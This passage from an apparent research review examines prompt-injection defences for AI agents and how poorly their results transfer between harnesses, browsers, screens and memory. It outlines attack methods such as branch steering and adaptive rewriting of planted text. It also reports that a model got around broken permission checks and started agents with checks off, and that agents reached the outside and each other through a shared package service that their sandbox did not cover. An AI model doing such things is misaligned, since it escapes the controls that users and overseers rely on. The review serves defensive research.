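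Testing both systems with the same attacker can still favour one of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes tests by Gray Swan in which an automated attacker planted instructions in 85 recorded agent runs. The report advises caution in comparing models on these results, because the attacker had trained against Claude models and because replaying a recorded run on a different model can produce odd behaviour. An attacker trained in one harness could similarly distort a comparison between architectures.

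## Moving a defence to another kind of agent

An attack that works on one agent may fail on another, and so may a defence. Evidence about whether attacks transfer between agents is a poor guide to whether defences do, and vice versa. If a planted instruction fools a model in one coding harness but not in another, we learn something about the harnesses, but not whether a defence such as Progent would protect either of them. Researchers have studied the transfer of attacks far more than the transfer of defences, partly because replaying an attack takes only its text, while a defence can need rebuilding for the new agent.

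### Attacks in a new harness

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on programming and system administration tasks. They used Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple harness in which the model's only tool is a command line. They planted instructions in places such as project files and program output, and on average 19.6% of the attacks succeeded.

They then replayed some of the attacks that had worked in Claude Code and Codex, which give the model more structured tools. The model and the task stayed the same. Of the 456 replayed attacks, 102 (22.4%) still worked. The share ranged from 9.3% for GPT-5 Nano in Codex to 35.7% for Gemini 3 Flash in Claude Code.

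The 78% drop is an unreliable estimate of the share of attacks that Claude Code and Codex stop. The researchers replayed only successful attacks, and a model may behave differently on a second run, so some of the drop would probably have appeared without a change of harness. In a sample that people also labelled, about 29% of the runs that the judging model marked as compromised were not, although that sample contained extra difficult cases. GPT-4o-mini, which accounts for more than half of the replays, completed only 20.5% of users' tasks in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex, so it may have failed at many attacks because it worked poorly in the new harnesses. Some of the attacks that failed in Mini-SWE-Agent might also work in Claude Code or Codex, but nobody replayed them.

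Replay also understates what an adaptive attacker would achieve, because such an attacker can keep the old texts that work and rewrite the rest. Even small changes may raise the success rate. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested six models on copies of popular websites. For two of the tasks, they altered at most a fifth of each planted text so that it mentioned what the user had asked for. The attacks' average success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on one task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on the other.

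### Attacks on a new model

Attacks also transfer between models, but more often from some models than from others. In the TRAP tests, attacks that beat GPT-5 also beat the other five models 82.5% of the time on average. For attacks that beat DeepSeek-R1, the average was 39.1%.

Much of this asymmetry follows from how often each model failed. GPT-5 followed 80 of 630 planted instructions and DeepSeek-R1 followed 273. The published percentages imply that 71 attacks beat both models, which is 89% of those that beat GPT-5 but only 26% of those that beat DeepSeek-R1. If the two models' failures were unrelated, about 43% of the attacks that beat GPT-5 would also have beaten DeepSeek-R1, rather than 89%. An attacker who can beat a strong model can therefore expect to beat weaker ones, as the Gray Swan competition also found. Korgul and colleagues did not test any defences.

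Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, found that attacks can carry over from one model to another even with a defence in place. They refined attacks against web agents running Qwen3-VL-8B, one defence at a time, then reused selected attacks, unchanged, on two other models behind the same defences. Averaged over the defences, the attacks succeeded 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of agent, compared with 97% to 98% on Qwen. An attacker could therefore practise on a private copy of the defence running a different model, where the target's operator wouldn't see the failed attempts. All three models are fairly small, so the figures may not hold for the strongest models.

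### What the monitor receives

Defences outside the model are harder to move because they depend on how the agent acts. Nearly all the results for CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and ROPE come from agents that call named tools. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES assume tools with clear meanings, which other kinds of agent may not have. The table shows the bill errand in five kinds of agent.

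| Kind of agent | What a monitor receives when the agent pays | What the defence then needs |
|---|---|---|
| Calls named tools | A transfer request with a payee and an amount | A rule about payees and amounts |
| Has a general command line | A command that could run almost any program | A way to work out what the command will do |
| Uses a web browser | A click, then a message from the browser to the bank | A description of what the bank's messages mean |
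| Clicks anywhere on a screen | The coordinates of a click | A way to work out what is under the pointer |
| Has lasting memory | Any of these, perhaps with an account number saved weeks ago | A record of where the saved number came from |

One agent can belong to several rows. A coding agent, for example, may have both a command line and persistent memory, and a defence that protects one may not protect the other.

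### Checking the browser's messages

Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, give the example of a user who lets an agent spend up to $50 in an online shop. A rule about clicks cannot enforce that limit, because a click at the same coordinates may buy something on one page and close a window on another. An agent can also easily get around rules about particular browser actions by accident. When the researchers forbade an agent to open a certain website directly, it could still reach the site by clicking on a search engine result.

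ceLLMate instead checks the messages that the browser sends to the website. The shop's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which lists the messages that matter for security and the action each one performs. They or another trusted party then write policies for those actions, which can allow an action, forbid it or allow it on a condition. When a user gives the agent a task, a language model picks the policies the task needs and fills in values such as the $50 limit. It works only from the user's request and the list of policies, so planted text cannot influence it. The user confirms the choice, and a browser extension then enforces it.

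Details that are easy to handle with a named tool take some work here. The total price may appear on the page but not in the order message, so the extension has to read it from a place the developers have specified. An agent could also get around a $50 limit by placing two $49 orders, so ceLLMate can count orders too.

If the user's bank published a sitemap, the monitor could identify a transfer no matter how the agent made it. But ceLLMate does not track where data came from, so it would allow a payment to the thief's account unless a policy limited transfers to, say, payees the user had already saved. It brings something like Progent's checks on actions to the browser, but not CaMeL's labels.

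To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely. They wrote scripts that pursued 12 attack goals directly on GitLab, a site for software projects, while the policies for an ordinary task were active. ceLLMate blocked all 12. This tested the monitor harder than planted text would have, because attacks in the existing benchmark for browser agents succeeded less than 17% of the time even without a defence. However, every goal required an action that the policy forbade, so the test does not show whether attackers could achieve anything useful through permitted ones. Meng and colleagues also did not measure how many tasks an agent could complete under ceLLMate. The extension made a series of page visits 7% to 15% slower.

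Choosing the policies is less reliable than enforcing them. Three models picked the right set for at least 94% of tasks in each of three categories. On the 32 shopping tasks that also needed a value such as a spending limit, they got both the policies and the values right 81% to 97% of the time. Some errors allowed more than the task required, and the user would have to notice them when confirming.

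ceLLMate also depends on other people's work. Websites would have to write sitemaps and keep them up to date, and where a sitemap omits an action the agent is no safer than before. The researchers wrote one by hand for 51 actions on GitLab. The system does not yet handle WebSockets, a type of connection that many sites use for live updates. It also assumes that the agent stays inside web pages and cannot open local files or change the browser's settings, which rules out agents that operate a whole computer.

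### CaMeL in front of a screen

A computer-use agent works in any program on the machine by looking at screenshots, moving the mouse and typing. Desktop programs have no common layer of messages for a monitoring system to read. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps a different part of CaMeL, the separation between planning and reading.

Their planning model writes a complete program before it receives any screen content. To find a button, the program calls a separate perception model, which processes the screenshot and returns coordinates. The program also contains checks, such as whether a login page is showing, and an interpreter chooses the next branch based on the result. The programs are long because the planner has to anticipate every situation that might arise. They average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and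 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo, and about half of each program handles situations that do not occur.

Foerster and colleagues report that the protected agent retained up to 57% of the performance of a frontier model on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop programs. This figure covers 109 tasks, apparently the ones that an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, and counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the protected agent completed 28% of them. Five attempts might be acceptable for editing a document, if something can pick out the best result, but not for paying a bill, because each attempt could send another payment. The undefended agent was limited to 15 steps and completed 38% of all tasks, compared with a published 58% with 50 steps. The 109 tasks therefore probably leave out many long ones, where planning everything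 in advance should be hardest.

The results for a small open model, UI-TARS, are similar. The protected agent completed 29% of all tasks in up to three attempts, and the undefended one completed 24.4%. Counting only the first attempt, the protected agent's score falls to about 22%. This loss is still small, which suggests that screen tasks depend less on constant observation than many people assumed. The planner accounts for most of the performance, since three very different perception models gave almost the same results with the same planning method.

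FIDES can also work this way. In five attempts, its version completed 67% of 60 tasks, and CaMeL's completed 65%. But FIDES calls the planner again at every step, which added nearly 30 times the undefended agent's token use, compared with 1.9 times for CaMeL.

The remaining security is much weaker than CaMeL's on named tools. Foerster and colleagues left out the policies, because a rule depends on what an action means and a click has no fixed meaning. That leaves only control-flow integrity, which guarantees less for clicks than for named tools. If a program contains one call to a transfer tool, the agent can make only one transfer. Limiting the agent to one click doesn't determine what that click does, because its effect depends on what is under the pointer.

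An attacker can exploit this by putting misleading content on the screen, so that the perception model gives a false output and the program takes a branch that suits the attacker. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". The attacker can use only actions already in the program, and an attack is harder if it needs several false outputs in a row. Foerster and colleagues expect redirecting a planned transfer to be among the harder cases. In the bill errand, though, a thief who has changed the account number needs no error from the perception model, which correctly reads the false number for the program to type in.

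Foerster and colleagues tested two extra checks against an attacker who knew the user's task and could roughly predict the program. The first compared the screenshot with the web page's underlying code and stopped an attack in one type of advertisement but not in another. The second asked another model for confirmation and missed an attack even when the researchers set it to tolerate many false alarms.

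A browser-level monitor could cover part of the gap. Meng and colleagues argue that ceLLMate prevents branch steering because it does not rely on the screen to interpret an action. They are right when the attacker's branch needs a forbidden message. If the agent is allowed to make one payment and the attacker changes which payment it makes, the monitor also needs a rule about the payee. Neither paper tests the two systems together.

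### Values from an earlier session

Lasting memory creates a different problem, because the monitor may recognise an action but no longer have a record of where its arguments came from. For example, an agent might save an account number from an altered bill in March, and the label showing the number's source may be gone by the time the user pays the same company in April.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tests attacks that work across sessions. An attack has to get planted text into memory, have the agent retrieve it in a later session that involves sensitive data, and then make the agent send that data out. A defence can interrupt any of these steps, but the choice affects how useful the agent remains. If the agent refuses to store anything that came from a tool or from its own earlier answers, the planted text never enters memory, but the agent also cannot recall a plan it proposed last week.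 Information-flow control acts at the last step. A policy can block the outgoing message because of the data it would carry, even if the agent has retrieved the planted text intact. The benchmark applies the standard two-label form of this rule to memory, with no new mechanism. The principle therefore seems to suit agents with memory, provided that data keeps its labels when stored.

*PerMIT* (2026) goes further and replaces the agent's memory with one that has machine-checked proofs of integrity. Part of its test on Trojan Hippo makes the component that reads memory fill in an email address from stored text, then tries to pass that address straight to the email tool, without needing to fool a model first. Like the scripts used to test ceLLMate, this checks the barrier directly, so the result should depend less on which model the agent runs. Developers would have to replace their existing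 memory system, which makes this defence harder to add to a finished agent than a check on tool calls.

### Progent on a command line

A more direct test is to move a defence to another kind of agent and attack it there. Nguyen and colleagues did this for two defences that work outside the model. Mini-SWE-Agent has no named tools for Progent to check, so they broke each shell command into parts and compared these with a list of permitted operations derived from the user's task. Their "CaMeL-style" defence applies to commands a policy fixed before the agent reads untrusted data. It takes this idea from CaMeL but leaves out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model. The table gives percentages for about 200 cases per model and defence.

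| Model | Attacks succeed, no defence | CaMeL-style | Progent | Tasks completed, no defence | CaMeL-style | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 48.5 | 41.5 | 43.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7 | 31.9 | 30.5 | 23.6 | 25.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5 | 55.2 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 25.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 27.1 | not recorded | not recorded | not recorded |

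Neither defence measurably reduced attack success on any model, and Progent cut the number of tasks completed by more than half on three of the models. Progent's designers had found that it stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with little loss of utility. A plausible reason for the difference is that many of the attacks in this test end in an unwanted change to a project's files or settings, and a coding agent can hardly work without permission to change files.

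The way INFUSE scores attacks may also hide some of the protection. A judge model marks a run as compromised if the agent's reasoning adopts the attacker's goal, even if the harmful action never takes effect. A monitor outside the model is meant to block the command that follows that reasoning, so a run in which it did so could still count as a successful attack. INFUSE has a second score, based on traces left in the test machine, which would be fairer to a monitor, but the published comparison of these two defences does not use it. The rise for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the only statistically clear change in attack success, but it is also doubtful, because a spending limit cut short many of that model's undefended runs in the main tests. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own adaptations of Progent and CaMeL, which seems right.

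An in-model defence needs no such adaptation. Meta SecAlign, the model trained to resist planted instructions, lowered attack success on the same benchmark from 25.8% to 11.5% in its small version and from 29.6% to 7.8% in its large one. The judge's score suits this kind of defence because it measures whether the model was fooled. But the benchmark's attacks did not adapt to the defence, and Meta SecAlign did very badly against the adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues.

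### Prompts and filters in longer tasks

Prompting defences are just as easy to move, but their results vary widely across settings. When the harness told the model to follow only the user's request and repeated this after every command, average attack success fell from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of INFUSE tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable on them. Two safety classifiers left attack success at about 44%. They were built to screen chat conversations, which are very different from text in files and program output.

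In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) got much poorer results from similar prompts. They tested six prompting and filtering defences on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with nine open models of up to 32 billion parameters and four kinds of fixed attack. Without a defence, attackers hijacked the models in 82% to 100% of cases, and the defences made little difference. Repeating the user's request after untrusted text raised Qwen3-14B's hijack rate by one percentage point, or about 6 cases in 576, which is better read as no effect than as harm.

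Zhu and colleagues attribute these failures to the multi-step setting, but they did not run the same defences on single-step tasks. Their study therefore shows that the defences are weak in multi-step agents, not that they are stronger in single-step ones. They recommend a detector that reads the model's internal state just before each tool call. Developers who use another company's closed model cannot see that state, so this defence would not work in many commercial agents. Determined attackers may also get past it, as many teams got past TaskTracker, a similar detector, in Microsoft's email contest.

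### The same defences on two kinds of web agent

The web-agent benchmark by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on whether a defence that works on one kind of agent also works on another. They tested ten defences on two kinds of agent with the same model. The browser-based agent receives a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields, while the screen-based agent receives only the screenshot. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked but could not see its parameters, and had up to ten tries per page. The table shows, for four of the defences, the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the attacker's goal.

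| Defence | Browser-based, fixed attack | Browser-based, adaptive attack | Screen-based, fixed attack | Screen-based, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | not reported | 92.0 | not reported |
| WARD-2B (detector) | 87.0 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 96.1 |
| SnapGuard (detector) | 15.9 | 80.6 | 24.3 | 78.3 |
| DeAction (a model that reviews each action) | 70.4 | 74.1 | 60.9 | 88.3 |
| ICD (worked examples in the prompt) | 90.9 | 95.2 | 36.9 | 69.8 |

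Averaged over all the defences, the adaptive attack succeeded about 92% of the time on both kinds of agent, but individual defences performed differently on each. ICD gave the screen-based agent some protection and the browser-based agent none. DeAction worked better on the screen-based agent against the fixed attack, and better on the browser-based agent against the adaptive one. Even where DeAction's protection carried over, the rate at which it interrupted harmless runs differed, at 43 of 60 on the browser-based agent and 5 of 60 on the screen-based agent.

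Retraining a detector for the new attacks had a similar result. After the researchers trained WARD-2B on their attack pages, the fixed attack never succeeded on either kind of agent. But the false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the screen-based agent and to 76.7% for the browser-based one.

All of these defences are prompts, detectors or models that review actions. There is far less evidence for defences outside the model, such as CaMeL and Progent. None of the studies described here tests such a defence, with its policies switched on, in two kinds of agent against an attacker who adapts to each. The case for expecting CaMeL or Progent to work in a browser or on a command line therefore rests on their design. That design assumes that actions have clear meanings, but the actions of browser and command-line agents often don't.

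## What tests, proofs and independent checks can each establish

An attack success rate covers only the attacks that testers tried. A proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of, but only in agents that meet its assumptions. Independent checks matter for both tests and proofs because the people who build a defence usually choose its tests and its assumptions.

### No successes in 629 cases

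If a defended agent runs all 629 security cases in AgentDojo's first release and no attack succeeds, the true attack success rate may still be above zero. If the cases are independent, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 0.48%. With a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the bound *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is approximately 3/*n*.

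AgentDojo's cases aren't independent, though. They combine 97 user tasks with only 27 attacker goals, and a defence that stops one attempt to steal a login code will probably stop others. At the extreme, if all attacks with the same goal succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is 27 and the upper limit rises to about 10%. The correct limit is between 0.48% and about 10%, depending on how alike the cases are.

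Some test cases may also contain attacks that could never succeed. Narisetty and colleagues saw no successful attacks in AgentDojo's Workspace suite, even without a defence, so they checked whether their test was broken. The planted text did reach the model, which read it and still answered the user's question. But when asked directly, the model could achieve only three of the attacker's six goals. Cases built on the other three would have scored zero whatever the defence did, so they should not count towards the sample.

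Most importantly, the limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Nasr and colleagues found that AgentDojo's usual template never succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini. Running it another thousand times would have tightened the limit without indicating that their adaptive attack would work.

Very low attack success rates also take many tests to demonstrate. Showing that fewer than one attack in 100,000 succeeds takes about 300,000 independent test cases with no successful attacks.

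### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. Narisetty and colleagues quote figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the success rate within *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^*k*, or about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The published rates are lower, so the attempts were not independent.

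The most likely reason is that some scenarios are harder than others. If scenario *i* has a chance *p*ᵢ of being beaten per attempt, the share beaten within *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k* across all scenarios. This share cannot exceed what it would be if every scenario had the same average chance, because the easy scenarios are beaten early and further attempts on them add nothing.

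The table compares the published figures with three simple models, in percent. The last two are invented, with numbers chosen to fit.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published for Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 33.6 | 63.0 | not reported |
| Every scenario has a 4.7% chance per attempt | 4.7 | 38.2 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| 63% of scenarios have a 7.5% chance, the rest none | 4.7 | 34.1 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
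| 61% have a 7.7% chance, the rest 0.05% | 4.7 | 33.8 | 62.9 | 76.3 |

Both invented models match the published figures to within about half a percentage point, but their predictions differ beyond a hundred attempts. In one, the hard scenarios are impossible to beat, so the attacker's success rate stays at 63% however many attempts follow. In the other, they are only very hard, and the attacker beats nearly all of them within 10,000 attempts. A test that stops at a hundred attempts can't tell the two apart, so it gives no basis for predicting how the agent would do against an attacker who keeps trying.

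CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, found a similar pattern in January 2025, when 25 attack attempts raised the average success rate only from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, the rate would have passed 98% by the fifth.

An attacker who learns from failure can succeed more often than a constant chance per try would predict. In the study by Kurakin and colleagues, the attacker beat Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and 34% within 320. A constant chance per try would have given about 26% within 320. With only 100 scenarios, the difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that the success rate levels off once the attacker has beaten the easy scenarios.

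### What the companies report

In 2026, AI companies published attack success rates for several kinds of agent, and sometimes for several numbers of attempts. VentureBeat describes an especially wide spread for Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks in a coding environment never succeeded, even with 200 attempts. On a graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. The coding result alone would therefore have given a very misleading picture of the model's resistance to attack.

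Later Claude models did better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate would be about 2.3%, which is good but far from a solution. On a benchmark by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Fable 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5.

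Small differences in this list mean little. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are two forms of the same model, with different safeguards for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, so the 0.2-point gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is probably noise or a side effect of those safeguards. Opus 5's lead over Mythos 5 is only 0.6 points. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the new model as the company's most robust so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

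OpenAI's figures show why test results have to make clear how the attacks reached the model. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), about 0.05% of automated attacks sent directly to GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, but the rate was higher for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. The bill errand involves the second kind of attack, so the 0.05% figure doesn't apply to it.

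OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resists injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A caution that OpenAI later added to the card's section on alignment also applies to injection tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

These results are not a basis for ranking one company's models against another's, because the attackers, scenarios and numbers of attempts differ. They also mostly measure the model rather than the defences around it. A developer adding a monitor to a browser agent can use them to estimate how often the monitor will have to act, but not whether it will stop the attacks.

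### What a proof covers

A proof about a defence outside the model usually establishes something like non-interference, which means that changing one group of a system's inputs makes no difference to a chosen group of its outputs. For secrecy, changing the secret data must not change anything an outsider can observe, while for integrity, as in the bill errand, the protected actions must stay the same when untrusted text changes.

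Let *t* be everything the agent receives from trusted sources, *u* the untrusted text and *A*(*t*, *u*) the protected actions that result. Non-interference requires that

*A*(*t*, *u*) = *A*(*t*, *u*′) for every *t*, *u* and *u*′.

In the bill example, full non-interference requires the agent to make the same transfer, or none, in two runs with the same request and payment records, even if the file contains the electricity company's account number in one run and the thief's in the other. The agent can pay an account from the user's records both times or refuse both times. It can't pay whichever account the file contains, although that is what the user asked for. The errand is therefore impossible unless the right number is also available from a trusted source, such as the user's confirmation.

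Defences for agents can offer a weaker guarantee and keep more of their usefulness. When ROPE refuses an altered bill, for example, the stranger's text does change what happens, because it stops the payment. Ma, Xiao and colleagues prove only that the verifier's decision *V* about a proposed account number *a* stays the same however the stranger rewords the text:

*V*(*t*, *a*, *u*) = *V*(*t*, *a*, *u*′).

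The model appears in this equation only as the source of the proposal *a*, and the proof covers every possible proposal. The proof therefore holds whether the proposal came from GPT-4o-mini, a much better model or one that the attacker completely controlled. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends this standard. Its threat model makes no assumption about how the agent's model behaves, and allows for hidden backdoors and for goals that conflict with the user's.

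A developer can therefore replace the agent's model without repeating the proof, but needs to repeat the utility tests because a different model may handle refusals badly. If a model helps to write the policy, the proof is still valid but the guarantee is weaker in practice, as ROPE's results with a poor router showed.

Applying the proof to a different architecture is harder, because it depends on the verifier's position, the list of guarded arguments and the division between trusted and untrusted inputs. If the agent gains a command line and pays the bill with a command that the verifier never receives, the equation still holds for the verifier but no longer protects the payment.

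An attacker gains nothing by proposing the same action repeatedly to a monitor that enforces a fixed rule. But the attacker can use extra attempts to search for an action that a badly written rule allows, and that action will then work reliably. Testers therefore learn more from trying many different actions than from repeating a few.

### Labels, policies and routes around the monitor

Every proof of this kind leaves some questions to ordinary testing, and the most basic is whether the labels are right. Narisetty and colleagues found that all the defences they surveyed were vague about how to assign labels at the boundaries of a real system, and they expect deployments to fail there. An email about a bill might include a header written by the mail server, text from the company, a quoted message from a stranger and an attachment from somewhere else. Somebody has to decide which of these to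 trust, and a proof that assumes the labels are correct can't reveal a mistake in them.

When researchers set the labels by looking at the benchmark's own attacks, as in the tests of FIDES, the benchmark results provide little evidence about labelling. A test of labelling would have someone who had not seen the attacks set the labels, and would count the fields that person missed.

A policy can also be wrong even if the monitor enforces it perfectly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a published attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that only required planting text in a file the agent would read. Claude Code asked for the user's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had mistakenly let one such command run without approval. The attacker obtained secret keys from the user's machine. A proof that the agent obeyed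 its list of approved commands would have been correct but would not have prevented the theft.

The third assumption is that no action bypasses the monitor. In the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, the agents ran in separate sandboxes that blocked direct internet connections, but they all used a shared service to download software packages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that this service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf, and that the agents also used it to communicate with one another. The restriction on direct connections may have worked as intended, but it did not cover requests made through the shared service.

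The September system card describes a smaller example from Anthropic's internal use of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic caught rare cases of the model working around broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it starting other agents with the checks turned off. These and some related problems occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. The model was trying to finish the user's task, and no attacker was involved. If an agent can start a copy of itself without a monitor, a proof about the monitored agent does not cover what the copy does.

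How thoroughly testers can check for routes around the monitor depends on the kind of agent. AgentDojo's Banking suite has 11 tools, so one person could check them all in an afternoon and confirm that each transfer goes through the monitor. A command line can run almost any program, so there is no complete list to check. Testers can only try the routes they think of, and finding no problems doesn't rule out routes they missed, just as finding no successful attacks in a fixed benchmark doesn't rule out attacks outside it.

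### A protocol for adaptive tests

Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol for testing defences outside the model against attackers who adapt. They would apply it to every such defence with working code, starting with Progent and CaMeL, on AgentDojo and on ASB, the other benchmark that Progent's designers used. The attacker knows the policy and tries four approaches:

- adjusting the planted text automatically to get past the particular monitor in use
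- making untrusted data look trusted, wherever an attacker can influence its label
- persuading the user to approve a harmful action
- looking for side channels in the monitor's fixed rules

The tester reports how many harmful actions the agent takes (attack success), how its utility compares with that of an undefended agent, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much extra computing the monitor needs.

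How a test counts actions can change its result. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats a forbidden action that the monitor blocks as a success for the defence, even if the model was completely fooled. In the coding tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the same run could count as a success for the attacker.

The number of approval requests is also valuable, because a defence can reach a very low attack success rate by passing every hard decision to the user. However, this number does not measure how carefully the user decides.

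The protocol has had only a partial trial so far. In their own test of Progent, Narisetty and colleagues used a single hand-written attack and did not report the number of approval requests. They did not try to forge labels, deceive a user or exploit a side channel. Progent does not track labels, so it would have been the wrong defence for testing some of these attacks.

Earlier results suggest two further gaps in the protocol. It doesn't set the number of attack attempts, although the Claude Opus 4.5 figures differ by a factor of 13 between one attempt and a hundred. It also uses only benchmarks in which agents call named tools, so a defence could pass every part of it and still fail in a browser. Repeating the protocol on a second kind of agent, with the attacks adapted again from the start, would address the second gap.

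### A scorecard for whole platforms

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 papers on the security of agents that can run code, keep memories and load third-party tools. It proposes eight measurements for a secure platform and checks whether ten existing benchmarks, including AgentDojo and ASB, cover them.

| Measurement | What it would show | Benchmarks that cover it |
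|---|---|---|
| Capability overreach | How often the agent goes beyond its declared permissions | 0 of 10 |
| Time to recovery | How long it takes to repair the damage | 0 of 10 |
| Provenance completeness | Whether each action and saved memory has a verifiable source | 0 of 10 |
| Plan changes | Whether a changed plan needs fresh authorisation | 0 of 10 |
| Persistence across sessions | Whether planted text still has an effect later | 1 of 10, partly |
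| Audit breadth | Whether the logs record everything an investigator needs | 0 of 10 |
| Time to containment | How soon withdrawing a permission takes effect | 0 of 10 |
| Efficiency under safeguards | How much useful work the agent still does | 3 of 10, partly |

The bill errand shows why these measurements might be useful. Suppose the thief's account number has reached the user's list of saved payees. AgentDojo would record one successful attack and reset. A real user would need to know which file the number came from, whether other payments had used it, and whether withdrawing the agent's permission to pay would stop a transfer already scheduled for Friday. Two defences with the same attack success rate could differ greatly on all three points.

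Chen and colleagues found similar gaps in the defences themselves. Of the 12 they examined, 11 at least partly controlled tool use, but none protected the agent's memory and only one dealt even partly with where the agent's tools came from. Only one of the 50 papers reported direct experience of running a defence in a real product.

The scorecard is less developed than the protocol. Chen and colleagues describe its measurements in words, without formulas or pass marks, and have applied them to benchmarks rather than to a working agent. Measuring overreach, for instance, requires a standard machine-readable list of what an agent may do, which does not exist yet. One person classified the papers, so some counts could change if someone else repeated the work. The review also stopped in March 2026, and its ten benchmarks did not include Trojan Hippo Bench, which does test attacks across sessions.

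Chen and colleagues also recommend testing products with their default settings. Researchers usually configure a defence carefully before they measure it, but many users will never change the defaults. If a monitor protects an agent only after an expert has written its policy, tests that use expert-written policies will overstate the protection most people get.

### Attack tools that outsiders cannot run

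A good adaptive test is hard to repeat. Kurakin and colleagues write that almost no published adaptive attacker can be run on a newly released model, because most researchers share neither the code nor the attacking model. The only open-source, reproducible attacker the team could find was Siren, which rarely succeeded even against older models.

As a result, many of the most important findings apply only to the models available at the time. Nasr and colleagues broke MELON and PIGuard with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, and an outsider who wants to know how the same defences would perform with a 2026 model has to build a new attacker. If the new attacker fails, the reason could be a better model or a worse attacker. Comparisons between architectures have the same problem, because if two teams test two kinds of agent with their own private attackers, nobody can compare their figures.

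There are good reasons to withhold these tools. When a researcher finds an ordinary software flaw, the vendor can usually fix it before the details are published. Nobody can fix a language model's tendency to follow planted text in the same way, so a published tool would work immediately against agents already in use and keep working for a long time. It might also become more effective over time, because an attacker driven by a language model gets stronger when its user switches to a better one. The least resistant models would be most affected. The danger also extends beyond simulations, since OpenAI's own attacker manipulated a real vending-machine agent.

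The argument for sharing is that secrecy hinders researchers more than well-funded criminals. The general method is public, and a well-funded criminal group can rebuild an attacker from the published descriptions. A graduate student testing a new defence may not have the time or money to do so, and will probably use AgentDojo's old template instead, as most evaluators do. Many defences then look strong because nobody outside a few large companies could test them properly. Secrecy also means that readers have to trust companies' reports about their own products. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its September system card itself, although it also used outside testers.

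Independent reruns have already changed some conclusions about defences. CaMeL, rerun in *SecureClaw*, and ROPE, rerun in AutoDojo, both performed worse than their designers had reported. These reruns were possible only because runnable versions of the defences were available. If attacks were as easy to rerun, the figures reported for them would probably need similar corrections.

The argument for withholding seems much stronger for a complete, automated attack tool that works on current models than for anything else. Researchers can publish how many attempts they allowed, what feedback the attacker received and the result of each case without helping a thief much. They can also let outsiders use a tool without handing it over. Anthropic already limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to people and organisations it has vetted. A government institute such as CAISI or the UK's AI Security Institute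 could hold several companies' attack tools on similar terms and run them against any defence a developer submitted.

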